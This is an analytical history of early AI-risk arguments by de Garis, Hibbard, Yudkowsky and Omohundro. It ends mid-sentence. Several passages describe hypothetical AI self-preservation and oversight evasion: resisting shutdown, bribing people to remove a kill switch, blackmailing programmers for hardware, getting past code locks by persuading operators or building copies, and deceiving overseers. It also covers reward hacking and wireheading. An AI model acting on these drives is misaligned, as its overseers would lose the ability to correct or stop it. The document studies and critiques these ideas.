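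De Garis therefore rejected Asimov's laws of robotics. A machine that alters itself at random may also alter the rules, however well engineers write them. Weld and Etzioni's constraints, published five years later, do not address this objection because their planner never rewrites itself.

He later supported the point with his own laboratory work. In *The Artilect War* (de Garis 2001), a book-length text he put on the web, he described how he had evolved neural networks for his doctorate. Each network had 16 neurons, each connected to itself and to all the others, which made 256 connections. Eight binary digits set the strength of each connection, so a string of 2,048 digits described a whole network. The method starts with, say, 100 random strings. Each network moves a pair of simulated stick legs, and the experimenter measures how far they walk. He copies the strings that did best, flips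 a few digits at random, splices pairs of strings and tests again, for hundreds of rounds.

The experimenter looks only at the score. De Garis considered this a great strength, because the method can produce networks more complicated than any engineer could design. He usually didn't try to find out how his networks worked. But the distance a network walks doesn't show what else it might do, and de Garis believed that engineers could build a brain with a quadrillion connections only by this method. The same uncertainty remains whenever engineers reward a network's output without examining its workings, whether or not they use evolution.

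De Garis claimed only that nobody could rule out that the machines would be hostile, and in 2001 he conceded that the chance might be remote. Uncertainty about their attitudes is not evidence of hostility, and a remote chance is weak grounds for predicting extermination. But the war he predicted requires only that people be afraid, and a remote chance may be enough to frighten them.

### Why nobody would stop in time

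De Garis defined an artilect as a machine beyond human control. Claim 4, the loss of control, is therefore true of artilects by definition, but the definition leaves open whether anyone would build one. He argued that military powers would. In 1989 he expected the decision about whether to build them to arise within 20 to 50 years, when there would not yet be a world state to enforce a ban. He argued that each power would keep funding the work because it feared the other side would build smarter soldier robots.

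By 2001 de Garis had named the United States and China as the rivals and added commercial pressure to his argument. He argued that if Japan respected a ban while Korea or China ignored it, Japan could lose its main industry. A ban would also be hard to police, since small-scale technology might let one person build an artilect, his term for a superintelligent machine, in a basement. Fredkin had made much the same point with his example of a paper boy.

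An army wants soldiers that obey, so military rivalry gives it a reason to build cleverer machines but not uncontrollable ones. Rivalry would lead to uncontrollable machines only if the cleverest machines are those that alter themselves. De Garis believed they are, so his account of the arms race depends on his view that evolution is the only practical method of building them.

Some people would also want artilects for their own sake. De Garis called them Cosmists, because he expected the machines to leave for the cosmos. They would argue that humanity has a moral duty to begin the next phase of evolution and that holding back would be a crime on a cosmic scale. He called their opponents Terras, later Terrans, after the Latin for earth. Terrans would resist at any cost because they think humanity's survival is at stake. De Garis considered the idea of sending the Cosmists to a distant planet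 to build artilects at their own risk, but the artilects might come back.

The 2001 text describes how this disagreement could become a war. Household robots get smarter every year, and people grow uneasy. Then a robot might poison its owners' drinks, or a network might blackmail its programmers into giving it more hardware. The public demands a ban, and in time probably every government adopts one. The Cosmists go underground, and a few hundred of them settle on an asteroid, where they pose as miners and develop weapons. The Terrans find out and threaten to destroy the colony. De Garis called this part speculation and said the details did not matter much.

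Seven years later, in a conference paper with the same title as the web text, *The Artilect War*, De Garis (2008) argued that the Terrans had to attack before artilects existed, because by then they would lose. The Cosmists, who have read the Terrans' arguments, prepare for the attack, so each side arms because it expects the other to strike.

This is the most original part of his argument, and it could hold even if claims 2, 3 and 4 were false. De Garis had the Terrans argue that it hardly matters whether their fear is well founded, because the fear is real. A war could break out over a machine that would have been harmless, provided enough people believed that someone was about to build an artilect and that it might kill everyone.

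De Garis's claim that fear would lead to mass killing is less convincing. He compared the confrontation to the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, which did not end in war. He thought this confrontation would, because the survival of the species would be at stake, not just that of a country. But a war fought with weapons that can kill billions would also threaten the species the Terrans want to protect, so they would have a strong reason to look for an alternative.

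De Garis cited votes held at his lectures as evidence of how bitter the division would be. He had expected about 10% of each audience to favour building artilects, but the results were usually between 40% and 60%. However, people who attend a talk on artificial brains are not representative of humanity, and voting does not show a willingness to kill over the issue. De Garis's own scenario did not rely on an even split, since he expected most people to side with the Terrans once the machines came close to human intelligence.

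### The extrapolation to billions of deaths

The 1990 article predicts a conflict on a "planetary and military scale" but gives no death toll. A later mailing-list post, *Artilects & stuff*, apparently from September 1999, quotes de Garis as saying that a war killing billions was almost inevitable before the end of the twenty-first century. He called this "gigadeath".

De Garis reached his estimate of billions of deaths by extrapolation. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, De Garis (2001) started from about 200 million political deaths in the twentieth century, including those from wars, purges and genocides, and wrote that extending the trend to the late twenty-first century gives billions. The 2008 paper raises the twentieth-century total to 300 million without explaining the change. Its graph of deaths in single wars goes from 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to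 20 million in the First World War, 50 to 100 million in the Second, and then "billions" in the artilect war.

De Garis did not say what kind of curve he drew, and the answer depends on it. Suppose the Second World War killed 75 million, the middle of his range. Deaths then rose from 1 million to 75 million in the 130 years from 1815 to 1945. The same three wars give very different predictions for 2075, another 130 years on:

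| How the trend continues after 1945 | Deaths in a major war in 2075 |
|---|---|
| The toll rises by another 74 million | about 150 million |
| The toll grows another 75-fold | about 5.6 billion |
| The toll grows at the rate between the two world wars | about 44 billion |

Only the middle row gives de Garis's result. The last row gives a death toll several times today's world population, which shows that three data points are weak support for a projection.

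The choice of wars is also a problem. The graph omits the Taiping Rebellion in China, which by common estimates killed 20 million people or more between 1850 and 1864. If it is included, the death toll of the deadliest war hardly rose between the 1860s and 1918. The graph also has no data point between 1945 and the artilect war. On the curve that leads to 5.6 billion deaths, a major war in 2005 would have killed about 550 million people, and no war since 1945 has come near that.

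Even a sound extrapolation would predict only how many people would die if a major war happened. De Garis said that gigadeath was the typical toll of any major war in the late twenty-first century, so the figure does not make a war over artilects more likely. His argument is left with the claim that weapons able to kill billions may exist. Such weapons already existed in 1989, and the philosophy article mentions the possibility of a nuclear war on that scale.

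### Which side de Garis was on

De Garis wanted people to build artilects and became more open about it over time. In 1990 he presented the Cosmist case only as a question. By August 1999, according to Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis*, the *New York Times Magazine* was quoting him as saying that "humans should not stand in the way of a higher form of evolution".

In his short 2001 essay, de Garis said he was both a Cosmist and a Terran, but he also wrote that human extinction would be a lesser tragedy than never seeing the birth of the artilects. He considered one true artilect "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings. In the web text, he called himself publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. He had presented both sides for about ten years without choosing, until his friends accused him of hypocrisy for expecting everyone else to choose.

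He published the argument as a book in 2005. According to a biographical article, *Hugo de Garis*, he presented arguments for each side throughout and concluded that he was a Cosmist. In the 2008 paper he described himself, like most of his audiences, as "highly ambivalent". That paper treats a third group more prominently, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.

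De Garis defended his preference with a story. A visitor with godlike technology comes to Earth three billion years ago, finds only bacteria, and changes their DNA so that they can never evolve into anything larger. As a result, there will be no animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis argued that if this would be a tragedy, so would refusing to build artilects, whose achievements we are too limited to imagine.

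The story conflicts with the rest of his argument. If artilects' wants are unpredictable, so is whether they will make anything as valuable as a symphony. De Garis measured their worth largely by processing speed, which he put at about 10¹⁶ bits per second for a brain and 10⁴⁰ for a hand-held artilect. But he admitted in 2008 that the fastest supercomputers were already close to the brain's rate and still far from intelligent by human standards. Speed alone is therefore not enough to establish claim 1 or the value of the machines.

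By then his work was also less isolated. Members of the extropians list, including Brian Atkins, discussed him in June 2000, and Goertzel co-edited the volume that contains the 2008 paper.

### Objections and replies

De Garis printed letters from his critics in the 2001 text and answered them. The objection that he said had made him think the most was that exponentially improving machines would settle whether they were hostile before Cosmists and Terrans had finished debating it. He replied that brain building was so hard that decades would pass between the first signs of real intelligence and explosive growth, while the public would need only five to ten years to react. He conceded that there would be no war if the interval lasted only a few years. His argument therefore depends on slow early progress, because a sudden intelligence explosion of the kind Good described would prevent the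 war and leave our fate to the machines.

Another correspondent suggested putting a bomb in every machine. De Garis answered that a machine of near-human intelligence would know about the bomb and, if it had a survival instinct, would want to remove it. It might bribe someone to help, perhaps with a cure for cancer. A network would be even harder to destroy, because people would depend on it. The reply resembles Fredkin's remark about cures. It assumes a survival instinct, but a general argument for claim 3 would have to show why machines would have one.

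Several readers thought that people could avoid the conflict by merging with the machines. De Garis called this naive, because it would work only if everyone changed at the same rate. He calculated that a few cubic centimetres of artificial brain could process about 10³⁹ bits per second, so a person who added them would do almost none of their thinking with the human part. He argued that Terrans would see such a person as an artilect in human disguise. This reply is strong against the hope that everyone would merge, but weaker against modest implants that leave people recognizably human.

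De Garis debated Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, in Zurich on 22 March 2000. The title of the account that Wikipedia cites casts de Garis as the Cosmist who fires "the first shot" and Warwick as the Terran. If the labels are fair, Warwick objected to building artilects but did not dispute that they would be dangerous, so the two men were having the dispute that de Garis had predicted. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, by contrast, took the optimistic side against de Garis in a BBC programme.

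Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, described *The Artilect War* as a religious apocalyptic scenario, according to *Hugo de Garis*. De Garis himself wrote that building godlike creatures filled him with religious awe, and he called Cosmism a "scientist's religion". Geraci's description is a reason to be wary of a story in which higher beings emerge from the destruction of ordinary ones, but it does not refute any particular step in de Garis's argument, since a prediction can resemble an apocalypse and still be right.

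### A conference, a moratorium and a world government

In the *AI Magazine* article, de Garis pleaded for a world conference on the "artilect debate". In the philosophy article, he discussed a ban, or at least a moratorium, on developing artilects beyond an agreed point. He wanted a skeleton world government within a generation to enforce it, and thought better telecommunications and a shared world language might make such a government possible. He also called for a new branch of applied moral philosophy.

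By 2001 de Garis opposed an immediate halt to the work. He argued that artificial brains would be too useful to give up for the next 30 years or so, and that humanity could decide later whether to go further. He also tried to warn the public. He wanted the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on "artilect ethics", and he helped found a small film company because he thought a frightening movie would reach more people than his book. The 2008 paper contains an appeal to philosophers but no call for a conference or a moratorium.

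De Garis did not look for a way to make artilects safe, since he thought their complexity made this impossible. This matters to his argument for a war because convincing evidence of safety would remove the Terrans' reason to fight.

Two of de Garis's original remedies, a worldwide ban and a global government, reappear in his later texts as steps towards the war. In the 2001 text, the ban drives the Cosmists into hiding. In the 2008 paper, he expected a global government by the middle of the century and predicted that the Terrans would seize it in a coup and use it to begin exterminating the Cosmists.

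## Hibbard's 2001 proposal and his dispute with Yudkowsky

In 2001 Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky each published a plan for making superintelligent machines safe, which de Garis thought impossible. The plans appeared four months apart, the closest thing to a simultaneous discovery in the early history of the subject. Hibbard worked at the Space Science and Engineering Center of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and wrote about visualization for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, which printed his plan as a column in February. Yudkowsky released his in June through the Singularity Institute.

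### Happiness as a built-in reward

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wrote that he had expected super-intelligent machines to have a dramatic effect on humanity since he took an AI course in 1969. He thought people would build intelligent machines within about 100 years, and that much more intelligent ones would follow shortly afterwards because the machines would help with their own science and engineering. He published the full argument in a 2002 book, also titled *Super-Intelligent Machines*.

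Hibbard measured a machine's power by how many people it could know. A person can know about 200 others well, but a machine running the servers of a future internet might know billions. He concluded in his 2002 conference paper *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* that such a machine could manipulate society in ways people would never understand.

His remedy relies on reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happens. The machine gradually changes its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time.

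Hibbard wanted to reward intelligent machines for human happiness and penalize them for unhappiness. Engineers would train fairly simple machines to recognize both in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the recognizer into a much more intelligent machine, where it would work like our inborn liking for food and warmth. Because an action may affect people only years later, the machine would also learn to predict future happiness and treat its predictions as rewards.

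He preferred this to Asimov's laws because laws are ambiguous and somebody has to judge how they apply. If the machines judge, there is no safeguard, and if people judge, the complexity of the cases will overwhelm them. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

Hibbard noticed a loophole in rewards too. A machine that maximizes average happiness may raise the average by letting unhappy people die. If one person's happiness is 9 out of 10 and another's is 1, the average rises from 5 to 9 when the second person dies. His solution in 2001 was that the machine should love people as a mother loves her children, valuing each one and giving the most attention to those who need it most.

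In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) turned this into two rules. The dead would still count, at the lowest possible score, so in the example a death would lower the average from 5 to 4.5. The machine would also give priority to the least happy person, a principle he took from the philosopher John Rawls. Taken literally, these rules clash once anyone has died, because the least happy person is then a dead one whom no action can help, and the machine has no basis for choosing between outcomes. Hibbard saw that inconsolably unhappy people could distort the priority rule in this way, but he did not apply the point to the dead.

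He also insisted that the machine have no values in its own interest. He expected it to develop some anyway, because it would learn to improve its predictions in order to serve people better. He considered such derived interests safe because they remain subordinate to human interests. This comes close to claim 3, but Hibbard dismissed the danger too quickly, since a derived interest is only as safe as the goal it serves. By 2005 he had seen part of the problem and added that a machine should acquire more computing power only if it expected a net gain in human happiness.

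### Yudkowsky's design

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly" for an AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, whatever its internal workings. His premises were harsher than Hibbard's. An AI might improve far beyond the human level very quickly, so a safe design could not depend on the AI having limited intelligence, believing falsehoods or submitting to force. (He also mentioned a version of the Riemann hypothesis example that Russell and Norvig's textbook later credited to Minsky.)

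Hibbard's machine would have a fixed reward, whereas Yudkowsky wanted one that could discover that its makers had specified its goals wrongly. Ideally, it would act well even if every programmer had misdefined good behaviour. It would understand what they had intended and improve on it, as people sometimes improve on the morality they grew up with. Hibbard (2003) wrote in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that the AI would sort the contents of human minds into layers, from what everyone shares to individual personality, and then work towards an altruism based on the more widely shared layers.

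Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky's design left words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined. He also pointed out that only a superintelligence could know people well enough to apply the definition of friendliness, so until the AI reached that level, programmers could guide it with whatever values they liked. Yudkowsky largely conceded this, calling the theory "confessedly incomplete" and agreeing that a finished one would have to specify how to teach the AI. Although correction was central to his design, he could not say exactly how the machine would recognize an error. Engineers could begin to program the goal Hibbard had named, but his proposal included no way to correct that goal if it was wrong.

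Yudkowsky pressed the point about correction on a mailing list in December 2002. He asked what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted. He also argued that a self-modifying machine would delete whatever part of itself changes its goals, because any change makes its present goals less likely to be met. A mistaken idea of happiness would then become permanent. Hibbard had replied to a shorter version of this argument that a robust learner would have a model of the world, but Yudkowsky could not see what difference that made.

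### The dispute over regulation

Hibbard expected corporations to build machines that valued profit, and governments to build ones that valued political and military power. In his 2003 critique he argued that the researchers' good intentions would not prevent this, because the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing billions of dollars, which only wealthy organizations could own. The computer scientist Bill Joy had advocated a complete ban, which Hibbard thought was hopeless because voters would not give up the prospect of wealth without work. He wanted instead to ban intelligent weapons and legally require other intelligent machines to love all people. He compared this requirement to safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

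Yudkowsky expected any regulations Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable", and he challenged Hibbard to name one specific rule that a government could enforce. Hibbard replied with a draft on 29 May 2003. Under it, any learning machine above a certain speed, which he guessed might be 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need to have human happiness as its only initial reward. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate. The government would run its own project, and under a milder version of the plan it would also license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams. Treaties would extend the controls abroad.

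Hibbard's plan depends on AI requiring large facilities that inspectors can find. He admitted he had no experience of regulation and listed ways the plan could fail, including the possibility that an AI would need only 10¹¹ operations per second. Fredkin and de Garis had both feared that a single person might build AI at home.

Yudkowsky disagreed with Hibbard about where the danger lay. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, so the problem was people doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI any set of values could give it values fair to the whole species, which left nothing to fight over. He also doubted that government workers could tell from a design whether it was safe.

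Hibbard's own draft supports this last doubt, because it would have written into law the kind of recognizer that he disowned three years later. But his concern about powerful owners does not depend on the wording of one rule. Yudkowsky's reply answers this concern only if everyone able to control a superintelligence is also too wise to misuse it, and he supported that claim mainly by saying he found the alternative hard to believe.

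### The smiling faces

Yudkowsky answered the draft regulation on the day Hibbard posted it. In the passage Hibbard quoted in his reply, Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the reward as well as happy people would, and that the machine would appear to work until it had the power to replace us.

Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would connect happiness with family life, shelter, freedom and friends, because it would have a model of the world. He compared this to the way a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice motivated him, but that he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

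In 2006 Yudkowsky put the objection into a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. He quoted the 2001 column and asked whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He also compared Hibbard's plan to a story, possibly apocryphal, about an army neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but learned to detect cloudy days instead. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the assumptions contradictory, since the AI would be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a human one. He also protested that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one kind of neural network.

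Yudkowsky responded by distinguishing the ability to tell things apart from the ability to classify them as the programmers would wish. If a machine is trained on three human smiles marked "plus" and on dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus", and later sees smiley faces, it can easily tell that they differ from human smiles. But the training examples fit both the rule "human smiles" and the rule "anything shaped like a smile". Nothing in the new pictures shows which rule the programmers meant, and greater intelligence does not supply that information.

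Yudkowsky also argued that the programmers would not correct the mistake in time. A young AI cannot fill the galaxy with smiley faces, he reasoned, so nobody trains it not to, and once it can, it is too powerful to correct. He wrote that the AI "*is* the code", so it would not review that code and reject a goal that looked foolish.

Hibbard replied that people agree almost unanimously about what is human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this consensus if it were rewarded when people agreed with its classifications. He had proposed such a design in 2004. One set of processes keeps relearning to recognize people and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognizes agree. Another set learns how to make those people happy. Hibbard now disavowed hard-wired recognition and asked Yudkowsky to quote the 2004 paper. Yudkowsky offered a footnote but saw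 no important difference, because tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" could supply the agreement.

Yudkowsky's objection to the 2001 design succeeds. The recognizer comes from relatively simple machines, and engineers freeze it before the superintelligence exists. The superintelligence may understand that a doll isn't a person, but its reward still depends on the recognizer, so it could make the dolls anyway.

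The objection is weaker against the 2004 design, which lets people correct the recognizer as new cases arise. The question for that design is whether the machine could fake or force their agreement. Yudkowsky also claimed more than he had shown. His example establishes that a learner might adopt the wrong rule, but he told Hibbard that the proposal would destroy the world, even though he had no method for working out which rule a given learner would adopt.

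Hibbard (2012) eventually conceded a different fault in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He wrote that the AI would maximize its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy, and he called the smiley-face argument moot. But Yudkowsky had begun his May 2003 objection by saying that "euphoride", a happiness drug, would satisfy the reward, and in 1972 McCarthy had described a machine that controls its designer to get its reward button pressed. In each case the machine is rewarded for a sign of success, which may be easier to produce than the success itself.

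By June 2006 Yudkowsky had also abandoned his own design, which he had set out in *Creating Friendly AI*. Apart from one standard piece of mathematics, he could not think offhand of a positive proposal in it that he would call correct, though he still stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

### Utility defined over a model of the world

Hibbard's later work dealt with a related fault called wireheading, after rats that neglected to eat so they could stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. The AI researchers Ring and Orseau had imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter what it observes. If the agent's reward arrives with its observations, it can use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

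Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and *r* the average reward it can earn without the box. Choosing the box is worth at least *p*, and not choosing it is worth at most *rp* + (1 − *p*). If *r* is 0.7, the agent will choose the box once *p* exceeds about 0.77, and it can raise *p* by exploring.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent starts with its history *h* of actions and observations, and looks for the model *q* of the world that best explains it. This is the model with the highest value of P(*h* given *q*) × P(*q*), where P(*q*) is greater for shorter programs. The agent then calculates

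> u(*h*) = the sum, over all *z*, of P(*z* given *h* and *q*) × U(*h*, *z*).

Here *z* is a possible history of the model's internal states, and U is the value of that history. The states can represent things the agent infers without seeing them. Hibbard illustrated the idea with his dogs. He could not see them but believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged from this that they were reasonably happy. Watching a film would change what he saw without changing what he believed about the dogs. Similarly, an agent that switches on the delusion box has a record of having done so, and if its model is good, it will not treat the altered observations as evidence that the world has improved.

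Hibbard supported this with two worked examples and acknowledged that he had no proof for a broad class of agents, but he proved that, under some common assumptions, an agent able to change its utility function would not choose to. In 2002, Yudkowsky had described much the same tendency as a defect. The tendency protects people when the utility function is right, but it also preserves any mistake in the function.

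Model-based utility helps protect against false observations, but tiny smiling faces would be real objects that an accurate model would include. Hibbard's agent finds people and their happiness in its model by searching for structures that match specifications, which may be texts, images or sounds. He warned that the specifications might match nothing. Part of Yudkowsky's objection still applies, because they might also match things other than happy people, such as the tiny faces.

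Another limit, which Hibbard noted in his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), is that errors in the agent's model cause errors in its utility function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example of a utility function that is based on the state of a model and directly endorses self-delusion. Hibbard replied privately that his own functions were different in spirit.

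### Whether they made the same discovery

In 2001, Hibbard and Yudkowsky both expected machines to surpass people and help to improve themselves. Both thought that evolution had made people selfish but that machines need not be, so safety depended on choosing a machine's motives well rather than on restraining it. Yudkowsky seems not to have read Hibbard's draft book until December 2002, so if Hibbard had not drawn on the Singularity Institute's work, the two reached these ideas independently.

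They agreed less about the danger. Hibbard mainly feared a machine that does what a corporation or an army wants, while Yudkowsky feared one that does what nobody wants. A law might prevent the outcome Hibbard feared, but a well-meaning builder who misunderstands the problem needs a better theory. This is partly why their remedies differed. Both men gave up their 2001 designs, so they cannot share credit for discovering a solution.

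Hibbard's later work is not independent of the institute. According to his own list of writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, in December 2012 he won a Singularity Institute prize for a safety paper and became a research associate at the renamed institute.

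## Omohundro's derivation of basic AI drives

Steve Omohundro asked how a superintelligent machine would behave regardless of its goal, whereas Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about which goal to give it. Omohundro's company in Palo Alto, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build software that could understand and rewrite itself, and he wanted to know what many rounds of rewriting would produce.

Omohundro presented an early version of his argument at the Singularity Summit conference. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro 2007) lists four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) puts the argument more simply, drops creativity as a separate drive and gives more space to how machines would protect their goals. A Polish trade magazine published a translation of the 2008 paper (Omohundro 2024).

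Omohundro's main example is a chess-playing robot. He claimed that, unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist shutdown, break into other computers, copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He argued that these behaviors follow from having a goal and don't need to be programmed in.

Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he added that a carefully chosen utility function can counteract a drive. His thesis is therefore about what happens by default, and a machine deliberately designed to accept shutdown is not a counterexample.

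### Self-improvement

Omohundro assumed a machine that has goals, acts to achieve them and can foresee at least some consequences of its actions. He made no assumptions about its design, which could use neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

Such a machine can change its own software and hardware. If it plays chess, a better search algorithm helps it in every later game, while a good move helps in only one. Software can run indefinitely, so the total benefit may be enormous, which gives the machine a strong reason to look for improvements. It also has a reason to study itself first, because a botched change could stop it from working or alter its goals.

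Omohundro argued that an intelligent machine locked out of its own code as a safeguard would treat the lock as another problem to solve. It might find a flaw in the software that confines it, or talk an operator into making the change. If engineers instead gave the machine an aversion to altering its code, it would have a reason to get the same benefit some other way, such as building an improved copy, hiring an outside agent, or adding a new layer of code that it could change without triggering the aversion. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro compared blocking all these routes to playing whack-a-mole.

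Omohundro allowed that a very carefully worded constraint on self-improvement might hold, but otherwise he thought people should accept self-improvement and direct it towards good ends. His premises do not support a conclusion this strong. The value of an improvement depends on how much work remains, so a machine with one game left to play has little reason to redesign itself. A machine may also lack the abilities it needs to get around a constraint.

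### Rational choice and the expected utility theorem

A machine that expects to rewrite itself has a reason to state its goals explicitly, since goals left implicit in its code might be lost in the next rewrite. It also has to weigh its goals against each other. A robot that plays both chess and checkers must divide its time between them without knowing how much an hour spent on a chess opening will help. A utility function solves both problems, because it states the goals explicitly and lets the robot compare the expected utility of each use of its time.

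Omohundro's reason for thinking that machines would come to choose in this way is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. An agent's preferences among lotteries have to meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
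- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other half of the gamble is the same.

If all four hold, there is a utility function U such that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

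> the sum of P(*o* given L) × U(*o*) is greater than the sum of P(*o* given M) × U(*o*),

where each sum runs over all outcomes *o*. Later theorists extended the result to horse races and other cases in which agents must estimate the probabilities for themselves.

To show why an agent should meet such conditions, Omohundro described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Memphis, this person pays to go to Chicago, then to New York, and then back to Memphis. If each journey costs $100, the person has spent $300 to end up where they started, and their preferences give them reason to repeat the trip indefinitely. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* has a version with slices of pizza, in which each swap costs one cent.

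Omohundro concluded that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility has some weakness that can make it lose resources for nothing. Evolution and markets remove only the weaknesses that a rival is already exploiting. A machine that examines its own design could find and fix the others before a rival exploits them. He therefore expected self-modification to lead towards greater rationality, even in a machine that starts out with only a few roughly rational parts.

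Omohundro allowed some exceptions. A machine with an inaccurate model of the world might become less rational by accident and do better as a result, although it could not plan this. A machine whose utility function includes another's welfare might give away computing power that it needs for its own calculations. Real machines will also only approximate ideal rationality, because exact calculation usually takes too many resources.

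The inference has a gap because the circular journey supports only one of the theorem's four conditions. Someone who violates completeness because they can't rank Memphis against New York may lose nothing by staying at home. An agent that enjoys travelling also gets something for its $300. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales reconstructs the argument from Omohundro's papers and later work, and argues that an agent can avoid exploitation without acting as if it maximized expected utility.

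A practical objection comes from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's Oxford institute, and two colleagues, who pointed out that people buy overpriced extended warranties but don't lose money on them repeatedly. A machine that was equally hard to fool would lose only small amounts, so it would have little to gain from becoming fully rational. It might even consider the change dangerous, because a utility maximizer sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out. This weakens the claim that all advanced machines end up as maximizers. The remaining drives don't require a full maximizer, since a machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without assigning a number to every outcome.

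### Protecting the utility function

Omohundro next assumed that the machine judges a change to its goals by its current goals. He imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who alters the agent's utility function to make it love burning them. Its future self would stop collecting books and start destroying them. By the agent's current standards, this is worse than its own death, so it has a reason to store copies of its utility function in several places and to use encryption and error correction to detect tampering.

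He described three situations in which a machine would change its utility function all the same:

- The function may refer to itself. If utility is the total time during which the machine's stored function reads "U = 0", the machine can score only by replacing the function with zero, after which it has no reason to do anything.
- Storing the function may take up much of the machine's memory. Deleting a part that it will almost certainly never need then frees space for other uses.
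- An opponent may be able to inspect the function. By adding a term that values revenge even at great cost, and letting the opponent see it, the machine makes its threats credible. Omohundro credited this case to Carl Shulman.

He thought the first two unlikely in practice. The third applies to promises as well as deterrence. Suppose a machine that makes paperclips expects its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would see that it has no reason to keep the promise once it is safe. It might then do better to rewrite its utility function so that it actually values their welfare.

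Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gave more examples of this kind. A poor machine might take a marketer's money to promote his products, a defeated military machine might accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones, and a criminal machine might agree to rehabilitation to avoid prison. He still expected machines usually to work hard to protect their goals. But a machine whose makers can switch it off is in much the same position as the defeated one, so it has the least reason to resist correction while they can still do so, unless it can deceive them.

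A machine's drive to preserve its utility function doesn't extend to every machine it builds. A chess robot that needs to do a lot of sorting might build a helper whose only goal is to find better sorting algorithms. Omohundro warned that designers could overlook this. For example, a rule that each robot may build only one child won't limit the number of robots if the child's utility function lets it build any number of its own.

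*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, by Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), examined the argument mathematically. They found that self-modification is harmless only if the agent anticipates what a modification will do and evaluates the future with its current utility function. An agent that instead evaluates the future with the utility function it will have later can choose one that is trivially easy to satisfy. Omohundro's conclusion, which he presented as a consequence of rationality, therefore depends on a particular agent design.

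### Guarding against counterfeit rewards

A machine needs a way to measure how well it is doing, and the measurement can go wrong. Omohundro's example from AI was Eurisko, a learning program that Douglas Lenat developed from 1976. Eurisko rated its rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule only searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which soon gave it a very high rating. Omohundro compared this rule to a parasite and saw the same pattern in counterfeit money, exam cheating and fake book reviews.

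Omohundro argued that an advanced machine would work to prevent tampering with its own measure of success. For example, a chess machine might keep a counter of games won. If its utility function concerns the games themselves, and its model of the world represents chess correctly, the machine can predict that simply raising the counter would win no more games and would waste time it could spend playing. So it has a reason to leave the counter alone and to protect it.

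His exception covers many machines. Suppose trial and selection produced the chess machine while it had no access to its own workings. Its utility function might then be "make this counter as high as possible", since winning was the only way to raise the counter. Once the machine gains access, altering the counter is the best action by that measure. Omohundro used this to explain why people become addicted to drugs, since pleasure is only a signal of what they want.

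De Garis selected his walking networks this way, by a score. The drive against counterfeiting utility therefore applies only when engineers have written the real goal into the machine, which is the hard part. Hibbard tried to do this in his later work, which defined utility over a model of the world.

### Self-protection

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument that a machine would resist shutdown to the observation that one meant to play good chess can't play while it is off. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, but that some people at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

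The machine could protect itself by sending copies of itself to distant places. A machine stronger than its rivals may have a reason to attack first, while a weaker one may do better to support institutions that protect the weak. Omohundro concluded that people should avoid building any system much more powerful than all the others.

Omohundro made an exception for machines explicitly designed to counteract these drives, for instance with a time limit in the utility function. He warned that a carelessly designed limit might lead the machine to build helpers without one.

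*Illustration: the chess machine's off switch.* A machine plays 1,000 games a year for up to ten years. After each year there is a 10% chance that its owners switch it off for good. It always plays the first year, plays the second with probability 0.9, the third with probability 0.9², and so on. The number of games it can expect is

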